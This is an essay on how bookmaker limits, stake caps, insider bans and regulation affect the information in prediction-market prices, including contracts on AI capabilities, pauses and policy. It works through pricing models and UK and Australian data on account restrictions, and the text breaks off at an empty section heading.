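# How bookmaker limits and regulation affect the information in AI risk markets

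## What does a betting price tell us, and who can be kept from betting?

A prediction market is a venue where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so people read its price as a probability. Asterisk magazine (2026) recounts Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices gather scattered, local knowledge better than any central planner could. The University of Iowa applied the idea in 1988 with its Iowa Electronic Markets. The two dominant companies are now Kalshi, which got its licence in 2020 from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of event contracts, and Polymarket, which settles its trades in cryptocurrency. Most of the money on both goes to sports, elections and crypto prices, but both also list contracts on AI.

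One Polymarket contract in October 2026 was a bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. DeFi Rate, a site that compares prediction markets, explains that "best" in these contracts means first place on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In the middle of the month, Google stood at 70% and Anthropic at 23%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. A trader who doubted Google could therefore buy "no" for about 30 cents. The contract would pay $1 if Google didn't finish first, a gain of 70 cents, and nothing if it did. For a trader who puts the chance of a Google loss at p, the expected gain in dollars is p × 0.70 − (1 − p) × 0.30 = p − 0.30. So buying makes sense only for people who think the chance is above 30%, and selling only for people who think it is below. Their trades push the price to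 a level where the two sides balance, which is why 30 cents is read as a 30% chance.

A betting price gives only an approximate probability. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offers a contract on the range from $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion at 21 cents for "yes" and 85 cents for "no". Buying "no" at 85 cents amounts to selling "yes" at 15, and the displayed 18% is the midpoint between 15 and 21. Someone who thinks the true chance is 20% has no reason to trade in either direction, so the price doesn't reflect that opinion. Fees also distort prices. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026), a survey for the American Institute for Boys and Men, cites a calculation by the statistician Harry Crane in which differences in fees made Kamala Harris's apparent chance of winning the 2024 election range from about 46% to 52% across four markets. Prices also give more weight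 to opinions with more money behind them, so a rich trader counts for more than a poor one with the same opinion.

Readers of betting prices rarely consider who was betting. On 10 October 2026 Polymarket announced a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called the figure too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore, because the traders had real money at risk. That argument is reasonable if the traders included people who knew something, and the people best placed to know were Anthropic's own staff.

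### Who loses when an informed trader wins

An informed trader knows, or has worked out, more about the outcome than the current price reflects. They make money by trading, and someone else loses that money.

A bookmaker sets odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets, so it loses money when they win. US sportsbooks kept about 10% of the money wagered in 2025, according to *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026), a report for the investment firm Contrary. Customers who win steadily reduce that margin. According to Gerlacher and Cohen, bookmakers protect it by moving their odds quickly and limiting customers who keep winning.

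An exchange matches customers with one another and earns fees whoever wins. The loser is another customer, often a market maker, a professional firm that keeps standing offers to buy and sell so that others can trade immediately. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a contract that pays if the Lakers lose, and news breaks that the team's star is injured. The contract is now worth more than the offered price, and whoever sees the news first can buy it cheaply. The market maker cannot ban that person, but it can widen the gap between its buying and selling prices or offer fewer contracts. Competition with other market makers limits how far it can go. The exchange Kalshi has an in-house trading team that also makes markets, sometimes at a loss, so some of what informed traders win there may come from the operator.

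An automated market maker is a program that always offers a price, which it computes by formula from what people have bought so far. The program's funder loses money to informed traders, but only up to a limit fixed in advance. In the best-known formula, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the funder chooses a number b, and the most they can lose in a yes/no market that opens at 50 cents is b × ln 2. If b is $100, that is about $69. A trader who knows that the event will happen, and buys until the price reaches 90 cents, pays about $161 for 220 contracts and later collects $220. The funder loses about $59, and the market price becomes more accurate. Unlike a bookmaker, a funder who wants a forecast has no commercial reason to turn that trader away.

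### How to score a price

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Calibration is narrower than accuracy. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

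If a market forecasts three events at 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens, the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.163. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25. If a trader knew the third event would not happen and could sell until its price fell to 20 cents, its squared error would drop from 0.36 to 0.04 and the average to 0.057. The difference between the two averages is the accuracy lost when a rule keeps that trader out.

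The squared gap between price and outcome is largest for confident mistakes. In late 2021 Kalshi had a contract on whether Germany's weekly COVID cases would pass 35,000. Asterisk reports that it traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit. Cases did pass 35,000, so the squared gap was 0.94. Trading in Kalshi's COVID markets averaged only $8,000 per market.

A well-calibrated market can still be uninformative. If half of a hundred events happen, a market that priced every one at 50 cents is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A market that priced fifty of them at 90 cents, of which 45 happen, and the rest at 10 cents, of which five happen, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. The two markets differ in price informativeness, which is how much of what is known about an outcome the price reflects. A restriction that shuts out informed traders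 could leave a market just as well calibrated but much less useful, so we cannot tell from a venue's calibration chart whether its restrictions do harm. We can tell from Brier scores, but only on comparable questions, since a venue that lists easy questions will score well whatever its rules.

### Three kinds of question about AI

Questions about AI risk fall into three groups, and different people hold the relevant knowledge in each.

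Capability questions concern what AI systems can do and whose systems do it best. For example, Kalshi has a contract on which company's model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench on 31 December 2026. LiveBench's operators regularly rewrite its questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. In late August, traders priced Anthropic near 60 cents, while the median estimate from an eight-member panel was 35%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Staff at the AI companies know which unreleased models are coming, but the panel and most traders do not.

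Incident questions concern harm caused by or with AI. Kalshi has a tradable contract close to this group, "Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?", which names xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and settles on reporting by The New York Times. It pays on a company's reaction to danger rather than on harm. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* records $27,258 of trading by February 2026, fourteen months after the contract opened. It also records one user's complaint that companies routinely delay models over safety concerns, which makes it hard to say what would count as a pause.

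Policy questions concern what governments will do. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a contract at 32% that pays if a bill regulating AI becomes law, such as one that forbids creating products with large language models, limits how developers train the models, or bars certain uses of them. Legislators and their aides have the early knowledge on these questions.

### Four ways of keeping people out

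In an account restriction, a bookmaker reduces the stakes that one customer may place, or closes the account. It does this because it pays the customer's winnings itself.

A stake cap limits how much a trader may put into a contract. Regulators and venues set caps to keep a market small, so that nobody can lose too much or dominate the price. PredictIt, a political market that a New Zealand university ran as an educational project, operated for years under a CFTC letter that excused it from registering as an exchange. The letter's conditions included a cap of $850 per contract and a limit on the number of traders in each market. According to Burch, a long legal fight ended with the cap raised to $3,500 and the limit on traders removed.

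Restrictions on time and place cover suspension, closure and geographic blocking. Venues suspend betting when news is breaking, to avoid trading at stale prices. Regulators and courts shut out venues that lack the required permission. Intrade, an Irish exchange with a strong record on US elections, barred Americans after the CFTC sued it in late 2012 and stopped all trading in March 2013. US states also try to enforce their gambling laws against federally licensed exchanges. Gouker (2026) reports in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?* that in November 2026 Kalshi was pausing in Utah while it won a reprieve in New York.

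The remaining restrictions apply to whole questions or whole classes of trader. Under US law the CFTC may ban an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, adds that the agency can open a 90-day review and require an exchange to delist the contract. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, an individual's death, war or US military operations. It was the first bill aimed at the prediction market industry to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*).

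Insider bans exclude people because of what they know. An insider is an informed trader who has non-public information through a job or other duty. Kalshi bars three groups from any given contract: employees of the organisation whose data settle it, holders of material non-public information about it, and people able to influence the outcome. It has a legal reason to do so, since trading on information from one's employment may violate federal commodities law, and a business reason, since outsiders will not stay long in a market where they keep losing to insiders. Kalshi now asks traders where they work before letting them trade in markets it considers higher risk, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds Employment Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It also banned a video editor for five years after he traded, with near-perfect success, on contracts about the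 YouTube streamer he worked for. His trades clearly broke the rules, though they were presumably very well informed.

### Do the restrictions spoil prices or protect them?

The argument that these restrictions make prices worse forecasts starts from that last example. Prices become more accurate when better-informed people trade against them, and several of the restrictions apply to those people in particular. Bookmakers limit customers for winning, and the insider rules exclude people for having inside information. A stake cap applies to everyone, but it holds a confident and correct trader to the same sum as a careless one, so the price may stop moving before it reaches the level that better-informed traders think is right.

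The rival claim is that restrictions protect prices from manipulation and from rich traders who are wrong. US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, as Cleary Gottlieb point out, and small markets on AI look like easy targets. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that tracks a Polymarket contract, shows 597 traders and liquidity of $13,492, which one wealthy trader could quickly overwhelm. Trading on Polymarket is generally concentrated, and Gerlacher and Cohen cite an analysis in which 2% of traders made 90% of the volume. A wrong price should attract better-informed traders who can profit by correcting it, but they must be present, free to trade and able to match the money on the other side. A cap that stops a manipulator also stops these traders.

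Manipulation of the outcome is a separate problem, and the case for restricting who can bet seems stronger here. An employee could bet against a model release and then find a reason to delay it, so the price would be accurate because the employee caused the delay. Letting more outsiders trade does not prevent this.

The evidence on volume doesn't strongly support either side. Asterisk analysed thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to March 2026. It found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, but found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. One explanation it offers is that much of the volume in a big market may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. Volume is also a poor measure of informed trading because it can include wash trading, in which someone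 in effect trades with themselves to inflate the figures. Burch cites a Columbia University estimate that about 25% of Polymarket's past volume was wash trading.

Burch also describes a comparison that casts doubt on the need for large stakes. In the 2003–04 American football season, forecasts on NewsFutures, which used only play money, were as accurate as those on TradeSports, where people bet cash. One season of one sport is a small sample, and football may be an easy case, because most of what matters about a game is public by kickoff. Much of what matters about an unreleased AI model is known only inside the company that built it, so a restriction that does no visible harm to the accuracy of football odds could still make AI prices much less accurate.

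## How does a limit on informed traders change the price?

Whether a restriction does harm depends on how traders' opinions turn into a price. In the simplest account, the price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each trader has. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives conditions under which this is exactly true.

Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling one's money is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. They treat the price as fixed and don't worry that their own orders will move it. They also have nothing else riding on the event, so nobody trades for insurance. A trader with wealth y who gives the event a probability q will then buy y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts at price p. The number is negative when q is below p, meaning that the trader sells. Purchases equal sales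 at only one price:

p = (y₁q₁ + y₂q₂ + …) / (y₁ + y₂ + …)

This price is the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, derive an average of the same form by assuming only that each trader's demand grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price. In their version, each trader is weighted by the money they commit for each point of that gap. They also point out that a large market isn't necessarily accurate. If most of the money is behind a wrong belief, more traders of the same kind only bring the price closer to that belief.

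### What a cap does to the average

Suppose 100 casual traders hold $850 each and think an event has a 30% chance. Five informed traders hold $34,000 each and correctly think it has a 60% chance. The informed traders have $170,000 in total and the casual traders have $85,000. Because the informed traders hold two-thirds of the money, the price settles two-thirds of the way from 30 to 60 cents, at 50 cents.

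Now the venue imposes an $850 cap, as PredictIt did for years. If each informed trader counts for only $850, the five have $4,250 between them and the price is (85,000 × 0.30 + 4,250 × 0.60) / 89,250, or about 31 cents, little more than a cent above what it would be without them.

That calculation treats the cap as a limit on wealth, but real caps limit stakes. At the uncapped price of 50 cents, each informed trader stakes only $6,800 of their $34,000, because traders with logarithmic utility never bet everything on an uncertain event. Under the cap, each would stake the full $850, while each casual trader, who barely disagrees with the price, would stake about $85. The price would then be 33 cents instead of 31. In both calculations, the cap removes more than 80% of the informed traders' effect on the price.

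By the same arithmetic, a cap can also make the price more accurate. In a second example, one trader with $170,000 replaces the five informed traders. This trader believes the probability is 60%, but the casual traders' 30% is right. The price again goes to 50 cents without a cap, but stays near 30 cents with the cap.

On average, the Brier score rises by the square of the gap between the price and the true probability. When the large traders are right, the cap widens this gap from 10 points to about 29 and worsens the score by about 0.07. When they are wrong, the cap closes a gap of 20 points and improves the score by 0.04. With these numbers, a cap improves forecasts only if large traders are wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. That threshold falls towards half as large traders hold more of the money. These estimates assume that either the crowd or the large traders have the right probability,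 which may not hold in real markets.

It can be hard to tell whether a large bet reflects information or manipulation. In 2024 a French trader put about $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket and pushed up his odds. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, use this bet to introduce their concern about large traders distorting prices. Samuel, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets*, a commentary by economists at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, use the same trader as an example of legitimate research, because he reportedly commissioned private polls before earning over $80 million. According to Crane and Strumpf, the economist Rajiv Sethi first suggested manipulation as the likely reason for the high Trump prices, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Trump's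 victory doesn't prove that the private polls were good, since the trader could have been lucky in a single election.

Smart and colleagues also simulated a large, biased trader entering a market. The price moved in proportion to the trader's share of the money, much as the weighted average implies, and then drifted back. It took longer to recover when the other traders followed the market price or were slow to change their minds. They conclude that limits on trade size are worth considering in election markets as a precaution.

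The recovery depends on every simulated trader getting a fresh, noisy reading of the true state of the race in each period. This assumption fits elections better than AI, because voters and pollsters supply such readings, while most people betting on an unreleased AI model get none. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a paper on bets about personal goals, cites evidence from Manifold, a play-money site, that randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders and less volume.

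### How far the price can be from the average belief

The average depends on traders having logarithmic utility. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) instead studies traders who care only about expected profit and have a fixed budget. Such a trader spends the whole budget on "yes" if the price is below their belief and on "no" if it is above. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about twice as many "yes" contracts as "no" contracts. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", so the market balances only if people spend about twice as much on "no". In general, the share of the money that belongs to people with beliefs above the price must equal the price.

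If the price is p, a share p of the money belongs to people whose beliefs are above p, but the price doesn't determine how far from it anyone's belief lies. The beliefs above p could all be close to 100% while everyone else's are just under p, making the average almost p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². Or they could be only just above p while everyone else's are close to zero, making the average slightly higher than p². Manski concludes that the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². A price of 50 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 25% to 75%, and a price of 90 cents with one from 81% to 99%.

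Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote their paper in response to a first draft that Manski circulated in 2004. They object that hardly anyone bets their entire budget on a small disagreement. With more ordinary attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, they found that the price was typically within one point of the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 election, TradeSports priced George W. Bush's re-election at 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush more likely to win. Under each of the assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried about beliefs and attitudes to risk, the average belief that fitted both facts was close to 55%. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise argued that risk aversion explains much of the puzzle Manski had raised.

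The reply is persuasive for elections, where most people see similar polls. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that it may fail when beliefs are widely spread, especially when they fall into two separate clusters. A market with a few company insiders and many outsiders could easily have beliefs like that, as the worked example does. Under Manski's assumptions, the uncapped price in the example is 60 cents and the capped price is 30, so the cap removes all of the informed traders' influence. The effect differs in size between the two models, but in both the cap pushes the price back towards the casual traders' beliefs.

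### Who pays for the research

The informed traders in the example already knew the right probability, but in practice someone often has to pay to find it out. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that this cost limits how accurate a price can be. If the price already reflected all the information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and the price would have no information to reflect. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

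In their model, traders choose whether to pay a cost c for information about an asset. The more traders pay, the more the price reveals to everyone else and the less each payer gains, so people stop paying once informed and uninformed traders do equally well. At that point

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² measures how closely the price follows what the informed traders know, with 1 meaning perfectly. The letter a stands for the traders' aversion to risk, and n for how much of the uncertainty research can resolve, relative to what it can't. When costs are small, doubling the cost of research roughly doubles the part of the informed traders' knowledge that never reaches the price. Grossman and Stiglitz also find that less cautious traders take larger positions and so make the price more informative. Their model has no stake cap, but a cap forces positions to be smaller and should have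 the opposite effect.

Suppose a contract is priced at 40 cents and its true chance is 50%. A stake of $850 buys 2,125 contracts, worth $1,062.50 on average, so the expected gain before fees is about $212. A trader who cares only about money would not spend $300 to discover that the price is wrong. To cover the cost of a $5,000 opinion poll, a trader would need to stake $20,000 at that price. Alternatively, 24 capped traders could split the cost, but their buying would push up the price before they had finished. Samuel and colleagues make the same point about limits that are too low. For the same reason, the French trader's private polls would not have been worth buying to trade on PredictIt.

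An insider, such as an employee who already knows a product's release date, can collect the $212 without paying for research. A tight cap therefore discourages outside researchers much more than insiders, though it leaves each insider with little influence on the price. Verstein (2025) argues in *Insider Trading and Position Limits* that position limits can do much the same job as insider-trading law. A cap does restrict how much an insider can take from other traders, but it also takes away the reward for research, which a ban on insiders leaves in place. The ban may even increase that reward. Samuel and colleagues note that insiders reduce the profits left for independent researchers, so some of those researchers stop looking for information.

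Informed traders also have less reason to trade when a contract takes a long time to settle. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. The expected gain is ten cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money could earn more elsewhere. In simulated markets whose traders were language models, these traders put about 75% of their wealth into four-day contracts but only 17% into two-year contracts. Paying interest on positions raised the two-year share to 62%. Real traders may respond less strongly, but even a market with no restrictions can attract too little informed money if its questions take years to settle.

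### How an informed trader's orders move the price

Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is implausible when five people hold two-thirds of the money. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) drops this assumption. Its model has one insider who knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders who buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. Competition keeps their average profit at zero.

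When total orders show more buying than usual, the market makers raise the price because the insider may be buying. The price is p₀ + λ(x + u), where p₀ is the starting price, x is the insider's order, u is the noise traders' order and λ is how far one extra contract moves the price. Kyle shows that λ is half the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. So orders move the price more when the asset's value is very uncertain and the noise traders' orders vary little.

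In a rough application to event contracts, the starting price is 50 cents, and the standard deviations are 20 cents for the contract's fair value and 1,000 contracts for the noise traders' orders. Then 100 contracts move the price by one cent. An insider who knows that the fair value is 70 cents will buy 1,000 contracts, because buying more would raise the price of all of them enough to reduce the total profit. On average, the price rises to 60 cents, halfway to the fair value, and the insider makes $100.

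If noise trading doubles, each order moves the price half as much. The insider buys 2,000 contracts and makes $200, and the price still rises to 60 cents on average. The insider's profit comes from the noise traders' losses. Without noise traders, the insider couldn't trade profitably, because the market makers would know who had sent every order. In a later presentation, Kyle (2023) says that noise trading makes a market more liquid and private information makes it less liquid.

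When there are many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the orders out to hide them, and by the end the price reflects everything the insider knows. Capping stakes or closing the market stops this process early. If the venue let the insider in the example hold only 200 contracts, the order would move the price by two cents at most, and by less once the market makers realised they had less to fear. Casual traders would get better terms, but the price would reveal less. Samuel and colleagues point to models in which several people with the same information race to use it and the price adjusts quickly. A rule that leaves only one of them free to trade could therefore slow that adjustment considerably.

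### Why keeping some traders out might help

Economists call a market maker's exposure to better-informed traders "adverse selection". A simple version of a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows how adverse selection widens the gap between buying and selling prices.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance based on public information. One trader in ten already knows the outcome, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be purchases, and if it isn't, 45% will be. A purchase therefore raises the probability of the event to 55%. A market maker who wants to break even must sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. If only one trader in fifty knows the outcome, the prices are 51 and 49 cents.

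The casual traders pay for this gap, and some of them will leave. If half leave, insiders make up 18% of the remaining traders and the gap widens from 10 cents to 18, which drives out more people. The gap also shuts out researchers with a modest edge, since someone who estimates the probability at 53% would buy at 51 cents but not at 55. This loss of traders is the best theoretical reason to think that excluding some traders could improve a market. Kalshi and Polymarket have made versions of this argument to the CFTC, though their fee income gives them a reason to favour insider bans whatever the effect on accuracy.

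Cheaper trading doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Suppose the event in the example is going to happen. If one trader in ten is an insider, 100 trades will typically include ten more purchases than sales, and market makers who draw the right conclusions will raise the price from 50 cents to about 88. If the ban cuts insiders to one in fifty, there will typically be only two more purchases than sales, and the price will be about 52. The ban then makes trading cheaper but leaves hardly any information in the price. This comparison assumes that casual traders keep trading when the gap is 10 cents. If they leave, the insiders have nobody to trade with and the price stops improving. Whether an insider ban helps therefore depends on how many casual traders it keeps in the market and how much researchers can find out without the insiders.

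### Where each restriction should matter most

A stake cap should remove the most information from the price when few people are informed. In the first example, five informed traders under the $850 cap brought the price to 31 cents. By the same formula, 100 would bring it to 45 cents and 500 to 55 cents, so a cap does fairly little harm when the relevant facts are widely known. Account restrictions target winners, so a bookmaker could remove most of the informed money while limiting only a small share of its customers. An insider ban matters most on questions like those about unreleased AI models, where outside research cannot fully replace what the excluded people know.

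Caps and account restrictions reduce what a good forecaster can earn, so their effect on a price depends on how much the research costs. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has scheduled a vote on an AI bill, and a stake of a few hundred dollars is enough reason to do so. Running expensive tests to compare AI models is worthwhile only if the expected profit is much larger. A cap could therefore have little effect on the price of one AI contract and make the price of another on the same venue much less informative.

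The restrictions should all matter less when traders can copy the price from another market. Someone who sees a contract at 50 cents on an open market and 31 cents on a capped one can buy the cheaper one without doing any research, and thousands of people can do this with $850 each. But *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* lists obstacles that could keep prices apart on Intrade and Betfair, a British betting exchange, including money tied up on both sites, exchange rates and the risk that one site would close.

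Copying also makes it harder to test whether restrictions do harm. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's 2024 election prices stayed close to those on Polymarket, Betfair and the bookmakers, but they couldn't tell from their data which venue had moved first. PredictIt was less accurate than the uncapped exchanges that year, but its traders could see the other venues' prices. Comparing a capped venue with open ones running at the same time probably understates the harm a cap would do if every venue had one, or if the capped venue were the only one to list the question.

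## Why do bookmakers limit winners, and does it make odds less accurate?

Sports bookmakers have long turned away winning customers, while other venues have priced the same matches and races without doing so. Sports betting is therefore a good place to test whether prices become less accurate when informed people cannot bet freely.

### How a bookmaker restricts a customer

A bookmaker first has to work out which customers are well informed, and their winnings reveal this only slowly. Decimal odds are the amount a winning $1 bet pays back, including the stake. Suppose a customer keeps taking odds of 2.10 on events that have a 50% chance. Each $1 bet pays back $1.05 on average, so the customer has a 5% edge. After 100 such bets the expected profit is $5, but luck alone will often move the result by $10 either way. It would take more than 1,700 bets for the expected profit to be twice the typical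 effect of luck.

Closing odds, the last odds on offer before the event starts, give a quicker test of a customer's skill than profits do. They are usually more accurate than earlier odds because they reflect late news and everyone else's bets. A customer who took 2.10 on a team that closed at 1.95 beat the closing odds. Someone betting at random should do this about half the time, so a customer who does it in 80 bets out of 100 almost certainly knows something, even if those bets have lost money so far. A bookmaker can therefore restrict a skilled customer before paying out much in winnings.

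Podesta and Thomas interviewed 17 bettors and consulted bookmakers, sports bodies and regulators for *Betting restrictions and online wagering in Australia*, a report commissioned by the Australian government. The bettors were mostly skilled gamblers with a grievance, so they do not represent bettors in general. One of them, a former trader at a leading Australian bookmaker, said a team of analysts there searched accounts for skilled customers and heavy losers. The firm restricted winners and people who lost less than about 5% of what they staked, and it raised heavy losers' limits to tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

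Bookmakers usually start by cutting the customer's maximum stake to a fraction of the normal one, called a stake factor. With a factor of 0.01, a customer may bet $50 where others may bet $5,000. One bettor's limit on Australian football fell from $8,000 to $4,000 to $10 over three weekends. Bookmakers also stop sending bonus offers, quote the customer lower odds than those on the public website, or refuse bets on particular sports. Some eventually close the account, while others leave it open with a stake factor of zero.

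Bookmakers can restrict a customer very quickly. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, by Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, retells a Guardian report about a customer of the British bookmaker Bet365. She deposited £30,000 and lost £23,000 of it in a day on horse races, and Bet365 emailed her the same day to raise her maximum bet. The next day she won £47,000 with the rest, and Bet365 cut her maximum bet on racing to £1. Two days of results are very weak evidence of skill, so a bookmaker that reacts this fast must also restrict customers who were only lucky. Some Australian bookmakers admitted to Podesta and Thomas that their automated systems restrict lucky customers too.

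### The case for restriction and the complaints about it

Bookmakers told Podesta and Thomas that gambling should be recreation, not a way to earn an income. They also pointed to their costs. Australian bookmakers pay sports and racing bodies to take bets on their events, typically about 2.5% of the money staked or 20–30% of the bookmaker's revenue from it. At 2.5%, a customer who stakes $100,000 a year and loses $2,000 costs the bookmaker $2,500 in fees, leaving it $500 worse off. This explains why some bookmakers restrict people who lose.

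Bookmakers also limit winners because they cannot study every event closely. Customers want odds on more and more sports, and some now use data services and computer models. Someone who specialises in one minor league may know more about it than the bookmaker's staff. If few other people bet on that league, the firm cannot cover a loss to the specialist with other customers' losing bets.

Grant and colleagues discuss a 2013 proposal by the economists Egon Franck, Erwin Verbeek and Stephan Nüesch that bookmakers sometimes deliberately offer overgenerous odds to attract customers. These offers cost little if the bookmaker can restrict anyone who bets only when the odds are too generous. If the proposal is right, some of a restrictive bookmaker's odds are advertisements, and we shouldn't expect them to be good forecasts.

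Bookmakers also limit customers for reasons other than skill, such as exploiting bonus offers, betting through other people's accounts, using automated software or appearing to be involved in match-fixing. A restricted account therefore doesn't always belong to an informed customer.

The law firm Wiggin defends the industry in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, arguing that customers have no right to bet and that a bookmaker may restrict them without giving a reason. Several of the Australian bettors accepted that bookmakers must make a profit, but objected that firms had encouraged them to bet more while they were losing and cut them off once they won. They also objected to the secrecy. Podesta and Thomas read the terms of 20 Australian bookmakers and found that all reserved the right to restrict or close accounts, usually deep in a long legal document.

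One complaint about limiting winners is that it makes odds less accurate. If most customers back the popular team, its odds fall. Skilled customers would push them back up by betting heavily on the other team, but the bookmaker refuses those bets. Ordinary customers then get worse odds, which are also less informative about the match.

### How many accounts bookmakers restrict

In early 2025 the Gambling Commission, which regulates betting in Britain, asked some of the largest online bookmakers how many accounts they had restricted for commercial reasons in 2024. The firms had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%, according to *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, a statement by the Commission's chief executive dated 23 July 2025 (Rhodes, 2025).

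About 62% of the restricted accounts had their maximum stake reduced and 52% were closed, which means many had both. Of the customers with a reduced stake, 59% could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum, and 22% could bet no more than about a hundredth.

Nearly 47% of restricted accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. Most winning accounts were therefore unrestricted, but that doesn't mean most skilled customers could bet freely, because an account counts as a winner even if its owner won one small bet and stopped. People who bet for a living stake far more than that, and the figures count accounts rather than money, so they cannot show how much informed betting the restrictions prevented.

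Surveys of keen bettors give much higher figures. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* describes a survey of almost 10,000 people in which 31.9% reported a restriction in the past 12 months, up from 25.6% in the paper's 2023 survey. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* suggests the gap arises because bookmakers target well-informed customers. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more seriously than most, but they also hold several accounts each, so the two sets of figures may well be compatible. If every account independently had a 4.31% chance of restriction, someone with nine accounts would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one restriction.

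Official figures elsewhere are lower or missing. *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone* (Edelstein, 2025) reports that the bookmaker BetMGM told the Massachusetts regulator it had limited about 1% of its accounts there. Australian bookmakers told Podesta and Thomas that they close fewer than 1% of accounts, but would not reveal how many they restrict. The bettors reported about eight restricted accounts for every closed one.

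### Rules that make bookmakers accept bets

Some Australian states require bookmakers to take bets from winners. The New South Wales Government's *Racing Administration Amendment (Approval Conditions) Regulation 2014* (2014) let the state's racing authority make bookmakers accept bets at their publicly displayed odds, up to a set amount. Racing NSW's *Minimum Bet Limits* (2022) put that amount at $2,000 for city races and $1,000 for others, but at $1,000 for all races at smaller bookmakers.

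These amounts are what the customer can win, not what they stake. The Western Australian Government's *Minimum bet limits* describes that state's rule the same way. At odds of 5, a $1,000 limit means the bookmaker must accept a $250 bet, which would win $1,000 on top of the stake.

A minimum-bet rule replaces near-total exclusion with something like a stake cap. Podesta and Thomas estimate that the bettors they interviewed had 15 to 20 accounts each. With 15 accounts at large bookmakers, someone could try to win $30,000 on a city race. At odds of 5, that would take $7,500 in stakes, and a 5% edge would earn $375 on average. That would pay for some research, though not much.

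Under these rules, bookmakers can still avoid some informed customers. In New South Wales the obligation begins only at 9 a.m. on race day, or in some cases 2 p.m., so bookmakers can refuse the early bets that would correct their first odds. Racing NSW's *Race Field Standard Conditions 5.7 (d) (9)* (2017) also excuses them from taking systematic identical bets from connected people, or bets from people who use software to copy odds from their websites without permission. Professional betting groups are probably more likely than casual customers to do either.

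Some bookmakers reopened accounts after the rules came in, but one bettor said they refused nearly every bet the rules did not require them to accept. A representative of a large bookmaker predicted lower odds for all customers, because firms would protect themselves against bets they could not refuse. In Victoria, fixed-odds betting on racing grew by almost 24% in the half-year around the introduction of its rule, but racing officials said the rule had made very little difference to turnover. Podesta and Thomas did not examine whether the odds became more accurate.

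### Restrictive and open bookmakers on the same football matches

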